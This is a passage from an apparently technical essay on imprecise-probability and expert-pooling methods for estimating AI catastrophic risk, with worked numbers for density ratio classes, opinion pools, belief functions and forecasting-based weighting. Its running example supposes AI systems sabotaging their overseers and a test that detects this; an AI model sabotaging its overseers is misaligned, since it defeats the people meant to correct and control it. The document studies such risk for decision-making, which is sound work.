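The same is true of marginalising, which means summing over a quantity that the decision doesn't depend on. Suppose a model contains both the rate at which an AI system sabotages its overseers and the rate at which they fail to notice. Summing both bounds over the second rate gives the bounds for the first. Wasserman (1992) proved in *Invariance Properties of Density Ratio Priors* that no other kind of class keeps its form under both operations.

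For the danger hypothesis, a committee can therefore record its set as two numbers, the central estimate and k. It updates the central estimate by Bayes' rule and leaves k unchanged. A contamination class can't be updated this way. With a central estimate of 3% and an ε of 0.1, an alarm turns the set into the interval from 10.0% to 36.8%. Describing that interval as a contamination class requires an ε of 0.27 and a central estimate of 13.6%, although Bayes' rule updates the original 3% to only 11.0%. A committee that reported 11.0% with its old ε would misstate its set.

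Rinderknecht, Albert and colleagues (2014), in *The effect of ambiguous prior knowledge on Bayesian model parameter inference and prediction*, prove that the possible predictions also form a density ratio class when a model's output follows exactly from its parameters. If the output is partly random, the possible predictions fit inside a density ratio class without filling it, so bounds taken from that class can be too wide. Wang and colleagues add that multiplying separate bounds for many parameters gives overcautious answers. For instance, if a forecaster's argument has six uncertain steps, each with a k of 2, the combined class has a k of 2⁶ = 64.

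### Data about an unknown rate

The constant k becomes a problem when the data are surprising. Walter (2013) points out in *Generalized Bayesian Inference under Prior-Data Conflict* that the likelihood cancels from the ratio u(θ)/l(θ), so the data leave the class as imprecise as before, whatever the sample size.

The earlier sabotage trials show the effect. The density ratio class in this table allows a k of 8.1 around the same central prior, under which the expected rate was about 20%.

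| Probability that the rate is above 50% | Before the trials | 3 sabotages in 20 | 17 sabotages in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate alone | 0.08% | 0.0003% | 44% |
| Density ratio class, k = 8.1 | 0.01% to 0.6% | 0.00003% to 0.002% | 9% to 86% |
| Its width in log-odds | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Contamination class, ε = 0.1 | 0.07% to 10.1% | 0.0002% to 0.07% | 1.8% to 99.99% |
| Its width in log-odds | 5.1 | 5.7 | 13.1 |

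Seventeen sabotages make the contamination class far wider, but the density ratio class keeps its width of 4.2 in log odds. Any claim with a central probability of 44% and a k of 8.1 gets an interval from 9% to 86%, even if the data contain no surprise, so the interval is not evidence of a reaction to the sabotages.

The members' expected rates are more worrying, because they average the prior with the data and don't show that the two disagree. DeRobertis and Hartigan found that, with enough data, the range of expected values depends on the standard deviation of the updated prior. When k is 8.1, the expected rate can lie about 0.82 standard deviations either side of the central answer. After 17 sabotages in 20 trials, the members' expected rates therefore range from roughly 43% to 55%, although the observed frequency was 85%.

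The same result clarifies Walter's (2014) remark, in *Density Ratio Class Models and Imprecision*, that no amount of data makes the prior imprecision vanish. The imprecision that persists is a factor of 8.1 either way in the members' odds on any particular claim about the rate, such as that it is above 15%. Their expected rates still move closer together as the standard deviation shrinks. After 300 sabotages in 2,000 trials, all the members expect a rate between about 14.4% and 15.7%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

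### Sets that react to surprise

One remedy is to build the set from beta distributions. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) explains that the set widens when prior and data conflict if both the prior's expected rate and its strength (the number of imaginary earlier trials it counts for) can vary. Suppose the expected sabotage rate runs from 15% to 25%. With the strength fixed at 25 trials, the range of updated rates is 5.6 percentage points wide after either 3 or 17 sabotages in 20 trials. If the strength can be anything from 5 to 25, the range is still 5.6 points wide after 3 sabotages, but after 17 it runs from 46% to 73%. *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (2016) uses such sets for the reliability of machine components, where a single prior would average out the conflict and give false confidence. *Sets of Priors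 Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (2016) refines the method so that the set also narrows when prior and data agree unusually well.

Density ratio classes can react too, if their two bounds have different shapes. Walter describes a version by Luis Pericchi and Peter Walley in which the upper bound is flat and the lower bound is a bell curve that touches it at the peak. In the sabotage example, the lower bound can take the shape of the central prior and touch a flat upper bound at a rate of about 17%. The size of the class, measured by the ratio of the areas under the two bounds, is then 5.2 before any trials. It shrinks to 1.4 after three sabotages in 20 trials and grows to about 47,000 after seventeen. The drawback is that the set starts wide, with the probability of a rate above 50% running from 0.03% to 72% before any trials.

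Frank Coolen, another statistician, proposed reducing k as data accumulate. Walter notes that this breaks Bayes' rule, and that it doesn't detect conflict either, because the reduction depends only on the number of observations. None of these remedies applies to the danger hypothesis, which has no spread of rates for the curves to cover.

### Computing with simulators

Wang and colleagues extend density ratio classes to models that can simulate data but lack a formula for the data's probability. They train neural networks on simulated data, once with the lower bound as the prior and once with the upper bound. The networks approximate the updated prior for any data, so the robust analysis takes about as much work as two ordinary ones. Calculating the updated size of the class also requires the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two bounds. Wang and colleagues obtain this ratio by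 rearranging Bayes' rule so that the unknown likelihood cancels.

They then use the size of the class to check for conflict between the priors and the data. If the class has become surprisingly large, the data probably fall where the priors have little weight. They calculate the highest probability, under any prior in the class, of a size at least as large as the one observed. A low probability is evidence that every prior in the class conflicts with the data.

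A large class almost never fails this test. In one example, an analyst combines 100 reliable measurements with 1,000 that may have a small bias. If the two averages differ by 0.3, three times the typical bias under the prior, the formula gives about 4% for a class of size 1.1 and about 80% for a class of size 100. The authors accept this because a very wide set of priors makes few predictions that data could contradict.

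Another example has five counts, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, and a Poisson model, in which the mean and variance should be equal. The sample mean is 1 and the sample variance is 5. With a class of size 3 and priors that peak near 1.3, the check gives 0.998 when the networks are given only the mean, 0.956 when they are given both summaries and 0.164 when they are given only the variance. The mean contains all the information about a Poisson rate, so the first two figures should be identical, and the gap between them measures the networks' error. The 0.164 is weaker evidence of conflict than it looks, because the authors' diagnostics showed that one of the networks used to compute it was unreliable.

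They also check whether parts of the data conflict with each other. For the counts, checking a whole class gave 0.793, which showed no conflict, but checking its two bounds gave 0.003 and 0.039. In their most realistic case, which uses the movements of 66 toads over 63 days, checking the bounds gave figures below 0.001 for all three classes they tried. This suggests that the movement model can't explain one-day and two-day journeys together, a problem that widening the set of priors wouldn't fix.

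When the two bounds have the same shape, the size never changes and this check is useless. Wang and colleagues suggest checking how improbable the data were under one of the priors. In the sabotage example, the central prior gave 17 or more sabotages a probability of about 6 in a million. With a k of 8.1, that probability can rise to at most about 1 in 20,000. The analyst would therefore know that the whole committee had been badly wrong, even though its width stayed the same.

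### The two classes compared

The density ratio class seems the better default for the danger hypothesis, because published estimates differ by multiplicative factors and the class can include a low estimate without also including near-certain doom. For rates that safety tests can measure, the contamination class has the advantage that its range of posterior probabilities widens when test results are surprising.

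| | Epsilon-contamination, any q | Density ratio class, single k |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of low estimates | Poor: reaching 0.38% from 3% also admits 88% | Good: the same reach admits only 20% |
| Estimates of exactly 0 or 1 | Can supply up to a share ε of a member's prior | Have no influence at any finite k |
| Evidence on a yes-or-no claim | Width stays the same, but ε and the centre need recalculating | Width and k stay the same, and the centre follows Bayes' rule |
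| Surprising data about a rate | The set widens sharply | The set keeps its width, so conflict needs a separate check |
| Eliciting the parameter | ε is a share of trust, usually set by convention | k follows from the lowest and highest odds an expert will defend |

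## Weighting estimates by expertise

Both classes start from a central estimate, which came from a single group in each earlier example. An analyst who trusts several groups to different degrees needs a way to combine their estimates. The interval from the lowest estimate to the highest doesn't account for trust, so the least trusted person's estimate can be one of its endpoints.

*A Note Against the Maximality Rule* similarly criticizes Walley's decision rule. Someone might put the probability that an AI pause reduces existential risk between 45% and 65%, and find some values in that range more credible than others. The rule does not take these differences into account, and permits them to support the pause, oppose it or do nothing.

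### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

An opinion pool is a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one. The linear pool is a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1:

linear pool = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Elkin's *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology* (2017) describes the weights as estimates of how reliable each person's opinion is. The geometric pool uses the same weights to average the log-odds, which is equivalent to taking a weighted geometric mean of the odds.

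Three published medians illustrate the difference: 0.38% from the superforecasters, 3% from the tournament's AI experts and 25% from the AI safety leaders. These groups answered different questions, so treating all three figures as priors for the danger hypothesis is a simplification. The table gives every estimate the same weight.

| Estimates in the pool | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
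| 0.38%, 3% and 25% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| The same three and one in a million | 7.1% | 0.25% |
| The same three and 99.9999% | 32% | 71% |

At the 5% threshold, a government that uses the linear pool restricts, and one that uses the geometric pool proceeds, although both trust the three groups equally.

The safety leaders, who are the most worried group, have by far the most influence on this linear pool, because their estimate of 25% supplies 88% of the total. If the superforecasters lowered their estimate from 0.38% to one in a million, the pool would only drop from 9.5% to 9.3%. With four equal weights, nobody can move the result by more than 25 percentage points.

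The geometric pool gives the most influence to whoever is furthest from the others in log-odds, in either direction. Adding one person whose estimate is one in a million cuts the pool by a factor of 13, and a single estimate of exactly 0 would make it 0. Without that extra person, an alarm from the sabotage test raises the pool from 3.3% to 12%, which favours restricting. Including them means the same alarm raises it only to 1%, which could change the committee's decision.

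In return, the geometric pool gives the same answer, 12%, whether the analyst pools before or after updating by Bayes' rule, because an alarm adds ln 4 to every person's log-odds and therefore to their average. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. The linear pool gives 29.5% if the analyst pools first and 23.2% if each group updates first, unless the weights are updated too. An alarm had a probability of 35% under the safety leaders' prior and 20% under the superforecasters', so Bayes' rule raises the safety leaders' weight from 33% to 45%, and the linear pool is then 29.5% in either order.

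Elkin doubts that a fixed average is always the right response to disagreement. If nine of ten equally qualified people agree and one doesn't, it may be more reasonable for the outlier to join the others than for everyone to move towards the outlier. Suppose nine say 3% and one says 25%. The linear pool is 5.2%, so a single dissenter changes the verdict from proceed to restrict. Elkin's advice would prevent that, though it assumes that the nine didn't copy one another.

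### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates used the geometric mean to argue that the danger is lower than most people in the field believe. Bates asked 42 people for the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument, assuming that someone builds human-level AI. Bates then simulated 5,000 forecasts, each made by picking a random respondent's answer for every step and multiplying the answers together. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponded to a probability of 1.6%. The ordinary average of the forecasts was 9.65%.

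Low answers strongly influence the result of this procedure. If one step gets 5%, the product can't exceed 5%. When Bates dropped the lowest 10% of answers, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

Critics replied that a person who has to act needs the ordinary average. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the chance of winning a bet is 1% or 49%. The overall chance is 25%, so the bet is worth taking if a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The geometric pool is 9%, so anyone who used it would turn the bet down.

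*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reproduces the fall in risk and explains why it is an illusion. Adding uncertainty to each of Carlsmith's inputs lowers the median result from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly moves. For independent inputs, the mean of a product equals the product of the means, so uncertainty alone can't reduce it. If the model lists the conditions for survival instead of the conditions for catastrophe, more uncertainty makes the danger look greater.

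The critics are right about how one person should handle their own uncertainty. If the weights are the probabilities that each estimate is the right one to adopt, the laws of probability require the linear pool. The geometric pool is more defensible for combining different people's estimates, and it suits forecasters who read the same evidence and whose errors scatter evenly in log-odds. It's hard to know which case applies to AI danger. The superforecasters and the safety leaders have read many of the same arguments, but they differ so much that only one group may be right.

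### From weights to a set

Weights can also determine the ends of a credal set, for example if the analyst trims estimates by weight instead of by headcount. Suppose the one-in-a-million estimate gets a weight of 5%, the 0.38% and 3% estimates get 35% each, and the safety leaders' estimate, which is itself 25%, gets a weight of 25%. Cutting 10% of the weight from each end leaves an interval from 0.38% to 25%. The drawback is that the lower end drops suddenly from 0.38% to one in a million if the lowest estimate's weight rises past 10%.

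Fitting a smooth curve to the estimates avoids the jump. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* fits one to the answers of people who reviewed Carlsmith's report. About 10% of the fitted distribution lies above a 17% chance of catastrophe, and 5% lies above 27%. But the tails then depend on the shape of the curve as well as on the reviewers' answers.

Shrinkage keeps every estimate and moves it towards the pool. If r is a person's reliability, from 0 to 1, then

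adjusted log-odds = r × own log-odds + (1 − r) × log-odds of the pool

With a pool of 3.3% and a reliability of 0.5 for all three groups, the interval narrows from between 0.38% and 25% to between 1.1% and 9.6%. An estimate of one in a million with a reliability of 0.1 moves to 1.2%, so it stays in the set but doesn't determine the lower end. Oddly, the set narrows as the analyst trusts people less, and it shrinks to a single prior of 3.3% if the analyst trusts nobody. That would make sense if unreliable people erred at random around a sound consensus, but part of the disagreement about AI danger is whether the consensus is sound.

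An analyst who can't settle on one set of weights can let the weights vary. Suppose each of the three groups must get at least 20%, and the remaining 40% can go anywhere. The most extreme pools then give one group 60%.

| Estimate that gets 60% of the weight | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| 3% (AI experts) | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| 25% (AI safety leaders) | 15.7% | 7.8% |

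For the linear pool, this is the same as contaminating the equal-weight average of 9.5% with an ε of 0.4 and limiting q to the three groups' estimates. The whole interval lies above the 5% threshold, so the committee restricts. The geometric pools fall on both sides of the threshold, so a committee using them remains undecided.

### Nested sets and higher stakes

All these methods need numerical weights, or at least limits on them. Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1983), in *Decision making with unreliable probabilities*, keep the set of priors and add a measure of how reliable each one is. The decision-maker drops the priors that aren't reliable enough and chooses the action with the best worst-case result across the remaining priors. Lowering the standard of reliability admits more priors, so the sets are nested.

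In the decision theorist Brian Hill's account, decision-makers use a narrow set of probabilities for minor decisions and a wider one, in which they have more confidence, for major decisions. Suppose an analyst is fairly confident in the interval from 1.4% to 7.8% and very confident in the one from 0.38% to 25%. After an alarm, the narrow set runs from 5.4% to 25%, and every probability in it justifies restricting. The wide set runs from 1.5% to 57% and leaves the committee undecided. The analyst could therefore support a month's delay to one system but not a permanent limit on all of them, even if the ratio of harms is 19 in both cases. Someone with a single prior would have to treat the two decisions alike, because multiplying both harms by the same number doesn't change the threshold for restricting.

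Hill's approach is easier to apply than averaging, because the analyst can rank the sets by confidence without giving each person a numerical weight. But it requires the widest set for the most important decisions, so indecision is most likely in those cases. Proceeding with AI and restricting it both have very high stakes, so the rule gives no reason to return to the narrow set.

Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, argues that even the endpoints of credal sets are too precise. A person who can't say whether their probability of rain is 79% or 80% can't say exactly where their interval ends either. Lyon instead proposes fuzzy credal sets, to which a prior can belong to some degree. He also presents evidence that combining single numbers and intervals in this way makes pooled judgments more accurate. A committee using a fuzzy set still has to decide what degree of membership a prior needs to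 block a verdict.

### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief published in May by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats unreliability as ignorance. It illustrates the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side definitely has a star, so your "belief" that a star will come up is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. If you guess that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance. Smith proposed these same belief functions as a cure for belief inertia.

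Lohn describes an expert's view with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. Suppose an expert puts catastrophe at 20% and the analyst judges the expert 30% reliable. The three numbers are then

certainty of catastrophe = 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

certainty of no catastrophe = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

ignorance = 1 − 0.3 = 0.70

Belief in catastrophe is 0.06, and its plausibility is 0.06 + 0.70 = 0.76. Epsilon-contamination gives the same interval. With a central estimate of 20%, an ε of 0.7 and no limits on q, the lower end is 0.3 × 20% = 6% and the upper end is 6% + 70% = 76%. The two methods agree in general when ε equals one minus the expert's reliability.

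Unlike shrinkage, this discount makes the set wider when the analyst trusts the experts less. But it also inherits the contamination class's upward stretch, so a worried expert can settle the decision with much lower reliability than a reassuring one. At a 5% threshold, an expert who says 20% needs a reliability of just over 25% for every member of the set to favour restricting. An expert who says 0.38% needs more than 95% for every member to favour proceeding.

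Lohn's stronger point is that people with very different views can give the same probability. Someone who says 25% may have weighed good evidence on both sides, with no ignorance left, or may have almost no evidence, with a certainty of 0.001 for catastrophe, 0.003 against it and ignorance of 0.996. Lohn converts both views to a probability by dividing the certainty of catastrophe by the sum of the two certainties, which leaves out the ignorance. Even people who answer 0.1% and 25% could have the same certainty of catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only over the evidence against it. Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

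### Combining two experts

Lohn then combines two experts who put catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If both are fully informed, the remaining 85% and 80% count as certainty that no catastrophe will happen. Multiplying their numbers gives

agreement on catastrophe = 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03

agreement on no catastrophe = 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

conflict = 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides what is left by 1 − 0.29. No ignorance remains, so belief and plausibility are both 0.042. The table shows how the results change if the experts are partly ignorant. The last column applies the 5% threshold to Lohn's figures.

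| Treatment of the two experts | Rule | Belief to plausibility | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance | Either rule | 32% to 100% | Restrict |
| The remaining 85% and 80% are certainty of safety | Dempster | 4.2% | Proceed |
| The remaining 85% and 80% are certainty of safety | Yager | 3% to 32% | Indecision |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% to 58% | Restrict |
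| Each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% to 59% | Restrict |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Logarithmic pool | 5.2% to 75% | Restrict |

The two experts' estimates, 15% and 20%, are well above 5%, yet Dempster's rule leads the analyst to proceed if she trusts them completely and to restrict if she mostly distrusts them. With full trust, the rule multiplies their odds, giving 15/85 × 20/80 = 0.044, or a probability of 4.2%. Multiplying the odds treats any estimate below 50% as evidence of safety. But an expert who started at 2% and reached 20% after studying the subject has found evidence of danger. If both experts started at 2% and then saw independent evidence, the analyst should divide the product by their prior odds of 1/49. The combined odds are then 2.16, a probability of 68%.

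Dempster's and Yager's rules assume the experts are independent. Elkin discusses a medical example from the philosopher David Christensen that shows why this matters. A doctor is 97% sure that a dose is correct, and a colleague is 96% sure. Christensen thinks the colleague's opinion should make the doctor more confident. Elkin disagrees when the two are equally competent and have the same evidence, because the colleague is slightly more worried about an error.

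For experts who have read the same material, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which takes a geometric average of each of the three numbers. This seems to suit published estimates of AI danger better, since many of them draw on each other. Lohn says the order in which experts are combined doesn't change the result, but that holds only if the analyst keeps track of the weights. Pooling two experts equally and then pooling the result equally with a third gives the third expert half the total weight.

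Lohn acknowledges that no combination rule is always best and that some produce paradoxical results. For instance, Dempster's rule divides by zero if one expert is certain of catastrophe and another is certain of safety. Analysts also have more practice estimating probabilities than belief and plausibility, so the new numbers may be less accurate. But they may be more accurate if judging an expert's reliability is easier than judging whether their claim is true, as it is with witnesses in court. Lohn's 30% is only an illustration, and anyone applying the method has to decide what makes an expert on AI danger reliable.

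### What counts as expertise

Knowledge of machine learning is the most obvious reason to give an estimate more weight. The danger depends partly on how AI systems learn, what they can do and whether safeguards work, and people who build these systems know most about that. They can dismiss a scenario that no real system could carry out, and they may notice a weakness that outsiders would miss. However, the danger hypothesis also depends on what companies and governments do over many decades, and people don't learn to predict that by training in machine learning.

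Skilled forecasters have practice turning messy evidence into probabilities and distinguishing a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. They may also be better than specialists at recognizing when a kind of argument is unreliable. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, superforecasters agreed with specialists on many predictions about future AI but still doubted that it would cause a catastrophe. This seems to be partly because they distrust abstract arguments with many steps, which often fail in unforeseen ways. If that distrust is sound, a superforecaster can be right to reject an argument without finding the mistake in it. The case for relying on their estimates is weaker if skill at short-range questions doesn't carry over to questions about 2100.

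Estimates from people who study catastrophic risk arguably deserve more weight because the question is their subject. Someone who wants to know whether a volcano will erupt asks a volcanologist, not a good general forecaster. Catastrophe researchers have examined how safeguards fail and how small failures spread, and they have considered outcomes that others rarely think about, such as permanent disempowerment. An unprecedented danger has no reliable base rate, so a forecaster who hasn't studied the arguments has little else to go on. However, people who already expect a catastrophe are more likely to choose the field.

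These claims are hard to judge without taking a side on the danger itself. Lohn notes that the concerned participants in the tournament's follow-up were more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were useful. An analyst who trusts those arguments will tend to give more weight to risk researchers, whose estimates are high, while one who distrusts them will tend to prefer superforecasters, whose estimates are low. Weights chosen this way can't resolve the disagreement, because they depend on which side the analyst already takes.

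Narayanan and Kapoor would defer little to any of these groups. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. On this view, expertise is a reason to examine the argument behind an estimate, which should get weight only if that argument holds up.

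An analyst could also divide the question by expertise. Machine learning researchers could estimate whether dangerous systems are feasible, forecasters could estimate how governments would respond, and risk researchers could estimate whether the damage would be permanent. Each group would estimate what it is best qualified to judge, but the analyst would have to multiply the estimates, so one very low estimate can dominate the result, as it did in Bates's survey.

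### Whether weights make the set redundant

A Bayesian who prefers single priors can object that anyone with weights should average the estimates and discard the set. *A Note Against the Maximality Rule* points out that assigning probabilities to the members of a set produces one precise probability. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* says that people can collapse their uncertainty to its mean when they have to decide. Until then, the spread is useful because it shows how far new information could change their minds.

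The main reply is that the weights are as contested as the priors. A sceptic might give 90% of the weight to the superforecasters and 5% to each of the other groups, which makes the linear pool 1.7%. A safety researcher who gives 90% to the safety leaders and 5% to each of the others gets 22.7%. To average their weights, they would have to agree on how much each of them should count.

Elkin describes a procedure, developed by Morris DeGroot, Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, that lets a group set its own weights. Each member assigns weights to everyone, including themselves, and adopts the resulting weighted average as their new estimate. The group repeats this until everyone agrees. Suppose a superforecaster whose estimate is 0.38% gives 20% of their weight to a safety researcher whose estimate is 25%, and the researcher gives 40% to the superforecaster. They converge on 8.6%, with two thirds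 of the total weight on the superforecaster's original estimate. The superforecaster counts for more only because they gave less weight to the other person. If they had given the researcher no weight, both would have converged on 0.38%.

Levi replies more directly that the evidence may not warrant an exact number. *Should you go with your best guess?* also argues against always settling on a best guess, since the evidence may not show that one outcome is more likely than, less likely than, or exactly as likely as another.

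Elkin adds that averaging can erase a point on which forecasters agree. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a 40% chance and a biased coin a 20% chance of landing heads, while another gives 60% and 80%. Both think the coin has nothing to do with the weather. If they average their views, they give rain and heads a 50% chance each, but they give both happening together a 28% chance, instead of the 25% it would have if the two were unrelated. Heads would then raise the chance of rain to 56%, and the forecasters should be willing to pay to see the coin land before predicting the weather. A set containing only their two original views avoids this problem, but a convex set also contains the average, so Elkin doesn't require credal sets to be convex. The problem can't arise for a single yes-or-no claim, but it could if an analyst averaged views on AI danger and pandemics together.

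The Bayesian can answer that giving each group a minimum weight of 20% is as much a choice as splitting the weight equally, and that allowing every possible weighting brings back the whole interval from 0.38% to 25%. This is a fair objection to claiming that the evidence requires any particular range of weights, but it has less force if the verdict is the same over a wide range.

With the linear pool, an analyst can calculate how wide that range is. Let w be the weight on the safety leaders' 25%. Even if all the remaining weight goes to the superforecasters,

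25% × w + 0.38% × (1 − w) > 5% whenever w is above about 0.19

A person who gives the safety leaders' estimate at least a 20% chance of being right should restrict, however they divide the remaining weight between the other two groups. If they give it less than a 9% chance, they should proceed, even if all the remaining weight goes to the AI experts' 3%. How they divide the remaining weight matters only if that chance is between 9% and 19%.

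## Using forecasting records to drop estimates

People's judgments about who is an expert on AI danger tend to depend on their own views of the danger. A record of past forecasts is a more neutral basis for trust. An analyst can use performance weights to give more accurate forecasters more influence on a pooled estimate, or use an alpha-cut to remove a prior from the credal set if it predicted past events much worse than the best prior in the set.

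### Weights from calibration questions

The best-known system of performance weights is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed in the late 1980s. *Expert Elicitation* explains that experts answer target questions, whose answers nobody knows, along with calibration questions from the same field that have known answers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) say the method treats experts as statistical hypotheses. The analyst tests the claim that an expert's probabilities are accurate.

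For each quantity, the expert usually gives a low, a middle and a high value, and puts the chance that the truth lies below them at 5%, 50% and 95%. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is accurate, the truth should fall in them about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is the probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly by chance:

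calibration score = probability that χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

Here N is the number of questions, the sᵢ are the observed shares, the pᵢ are the expected shares, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. If the truth falls in an expert's four ranges 3, 7, 8 and 2 times in 20 questions, the expert scores about 0.27. An overconfident expert whose counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.00014.

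The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a broad background distribution, so experts who give narrower distributions score higher. Each expert's weight is the product of their calibration and information scores, divided by the sum of these products across the panel. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* notes that calibration dominates this product, and that experts whose calibration falls below a threshold get no weight. In *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, a factor of 2 in informativeness counts as a very noticeable difference. The calibration scores in the example differ by a factor of about 1,900, which no realistic gain in information would offset.

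The weights can therefore become very concentrated. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 calibration questions, and two surgical residents received 93% of the weight. Across a set of patient descriptions, the pooled estimates of the risk of death within 30 days ranged from 20.7% to 62.7% with equal weights and from 11.9% to 50.8% with performance weights. Cooke and his colleagues report that performance weighting predicts better than equal weighting. But that result comes from panels whose calibration questions resembled the target questions, and there are no obvious calibration questions that resemble questions about AI danger.

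The nearest thing to a track record for estimates of AI danger is a survey about AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses answers from 421 people. Three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to outdo workers at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Some respondents gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. For each of five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it. For the combined revenue of three AI companies, only 58% did, and the median forecast of $16 billion was about half the actual $30.4 billion.

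So a fairly worried group was well calibrated on benchmarks but less so on AI's real-world effects. The survey doesn't show whether a less worried group would have done worse. Respondents who expected such AI after 2030 had slightly better scores for their benchmark forecasts than those who expected it sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### An alpha-cut on four AI questions

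An alpha-cut needs only the probability that each member of the credal set gave to what happened. Call the observed events E and choose a number α between 0 and 1. The analyst keeps a prior π if

π(E) ≥ α × the highest probability that any member gave to E

and updates the remaining priors by Bayes' rule. Kovach studies the same rule under the name "partial Bayesian updating". With α at 0 every prior survives, and with α at 1 only the best predictors do.

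The 2022 tournament included four questions about AI abilities that have since resolved. Three were about benchmark scores: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that each group gave to the actual outcomes, and the ratios and products below are calculated from those probabilities.

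| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.43 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 0.29 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.46 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.27 |
| All four, if independent | 0.0031% | 0.20% | 0.0155 |

If the four outcomes are independent, the superforecasters gave them about 1/65 of the joint probability that the experts did, and any α above 0.0155 drops the superforecasters. But all four depended on the progress of language models, so one surprise may have produced them all. If they were certain to happen together or not at all, their joint probability would equal that of the least likely one, the Olympiad gold, and the ratio would be 0.27. The ratio of the groups' average probabilities, 9.7% and 24.6%, is 0.39. With either of these ratios, an α of 0.1 keeps the superforecasters.

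The typical ratio for a single question is about 0.35. At that ratio, an α of 0.1 drops the superforecasters only if the four questions together carry at least as much information as 2.2 independent ones. They could easily carry less, because they have so much in common.

The choice affects the decision. Take a credal set that runs from the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by AI to the experts' 3%, with both again standing in for priors on the danger hypothesis. After an alarm from the sabotage test, this set runs from 1.5% to 11%, and the committee is undecided. Dropping the superforecasters at an α of 0.1 raises the lower end before the alarm to about 2.6%, and every remaining member then favours restricting after it. (The lower end doesn't reach 3% because a convex set also contains mixtures of the two groups' views, and some of those survive the cut.)

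The cut also compares forecasters only with others in the set, so surviving it doesn't prove skill. The experts gave the four results a joint probability of only 0.2%. If the set had included someone who gave each outcome an independent 90% chance, the experts' likelihood would have been about 1/330 of that person's, and an α of 0.1 would have dropped the experts too.

### The rest of the record

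Analysts who drop estimates based on four questions on which AI did surprisingly well will inevitably penalise forecasters who expected less of it. A fair test uses a list of questions chosen before anyone knows the answers. The tournament had 172 questions, and the 38 that have resolved cover bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI.

On the full set, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and these experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

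The superforecasters' caution about technology made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, the experts expected $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. An analyst who used the climate questions to decide which estimates to drop might therefore drop the experts'.

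Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians did not outperform trend extrapolation. The institute explains that the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that then didn't happen. This record is a poor guide to catastrophes, because a forecaster who always predicts that nothing dramatic will happen scores very well on such questions until a catastrophe occurs.

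Accuracy on the resolved questions had no significant correlation with estimates of risk by 2100, so dropping the least accurate individuals would probably leave the range of risk estimates about as wide. Dropping estimates based on the four AI questions narrows the set only because it treats each group as a single forecaster. To apply this cut properly, an analyst would need each person's answers to those questions and their risk estimate.

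### From capabilities to danger

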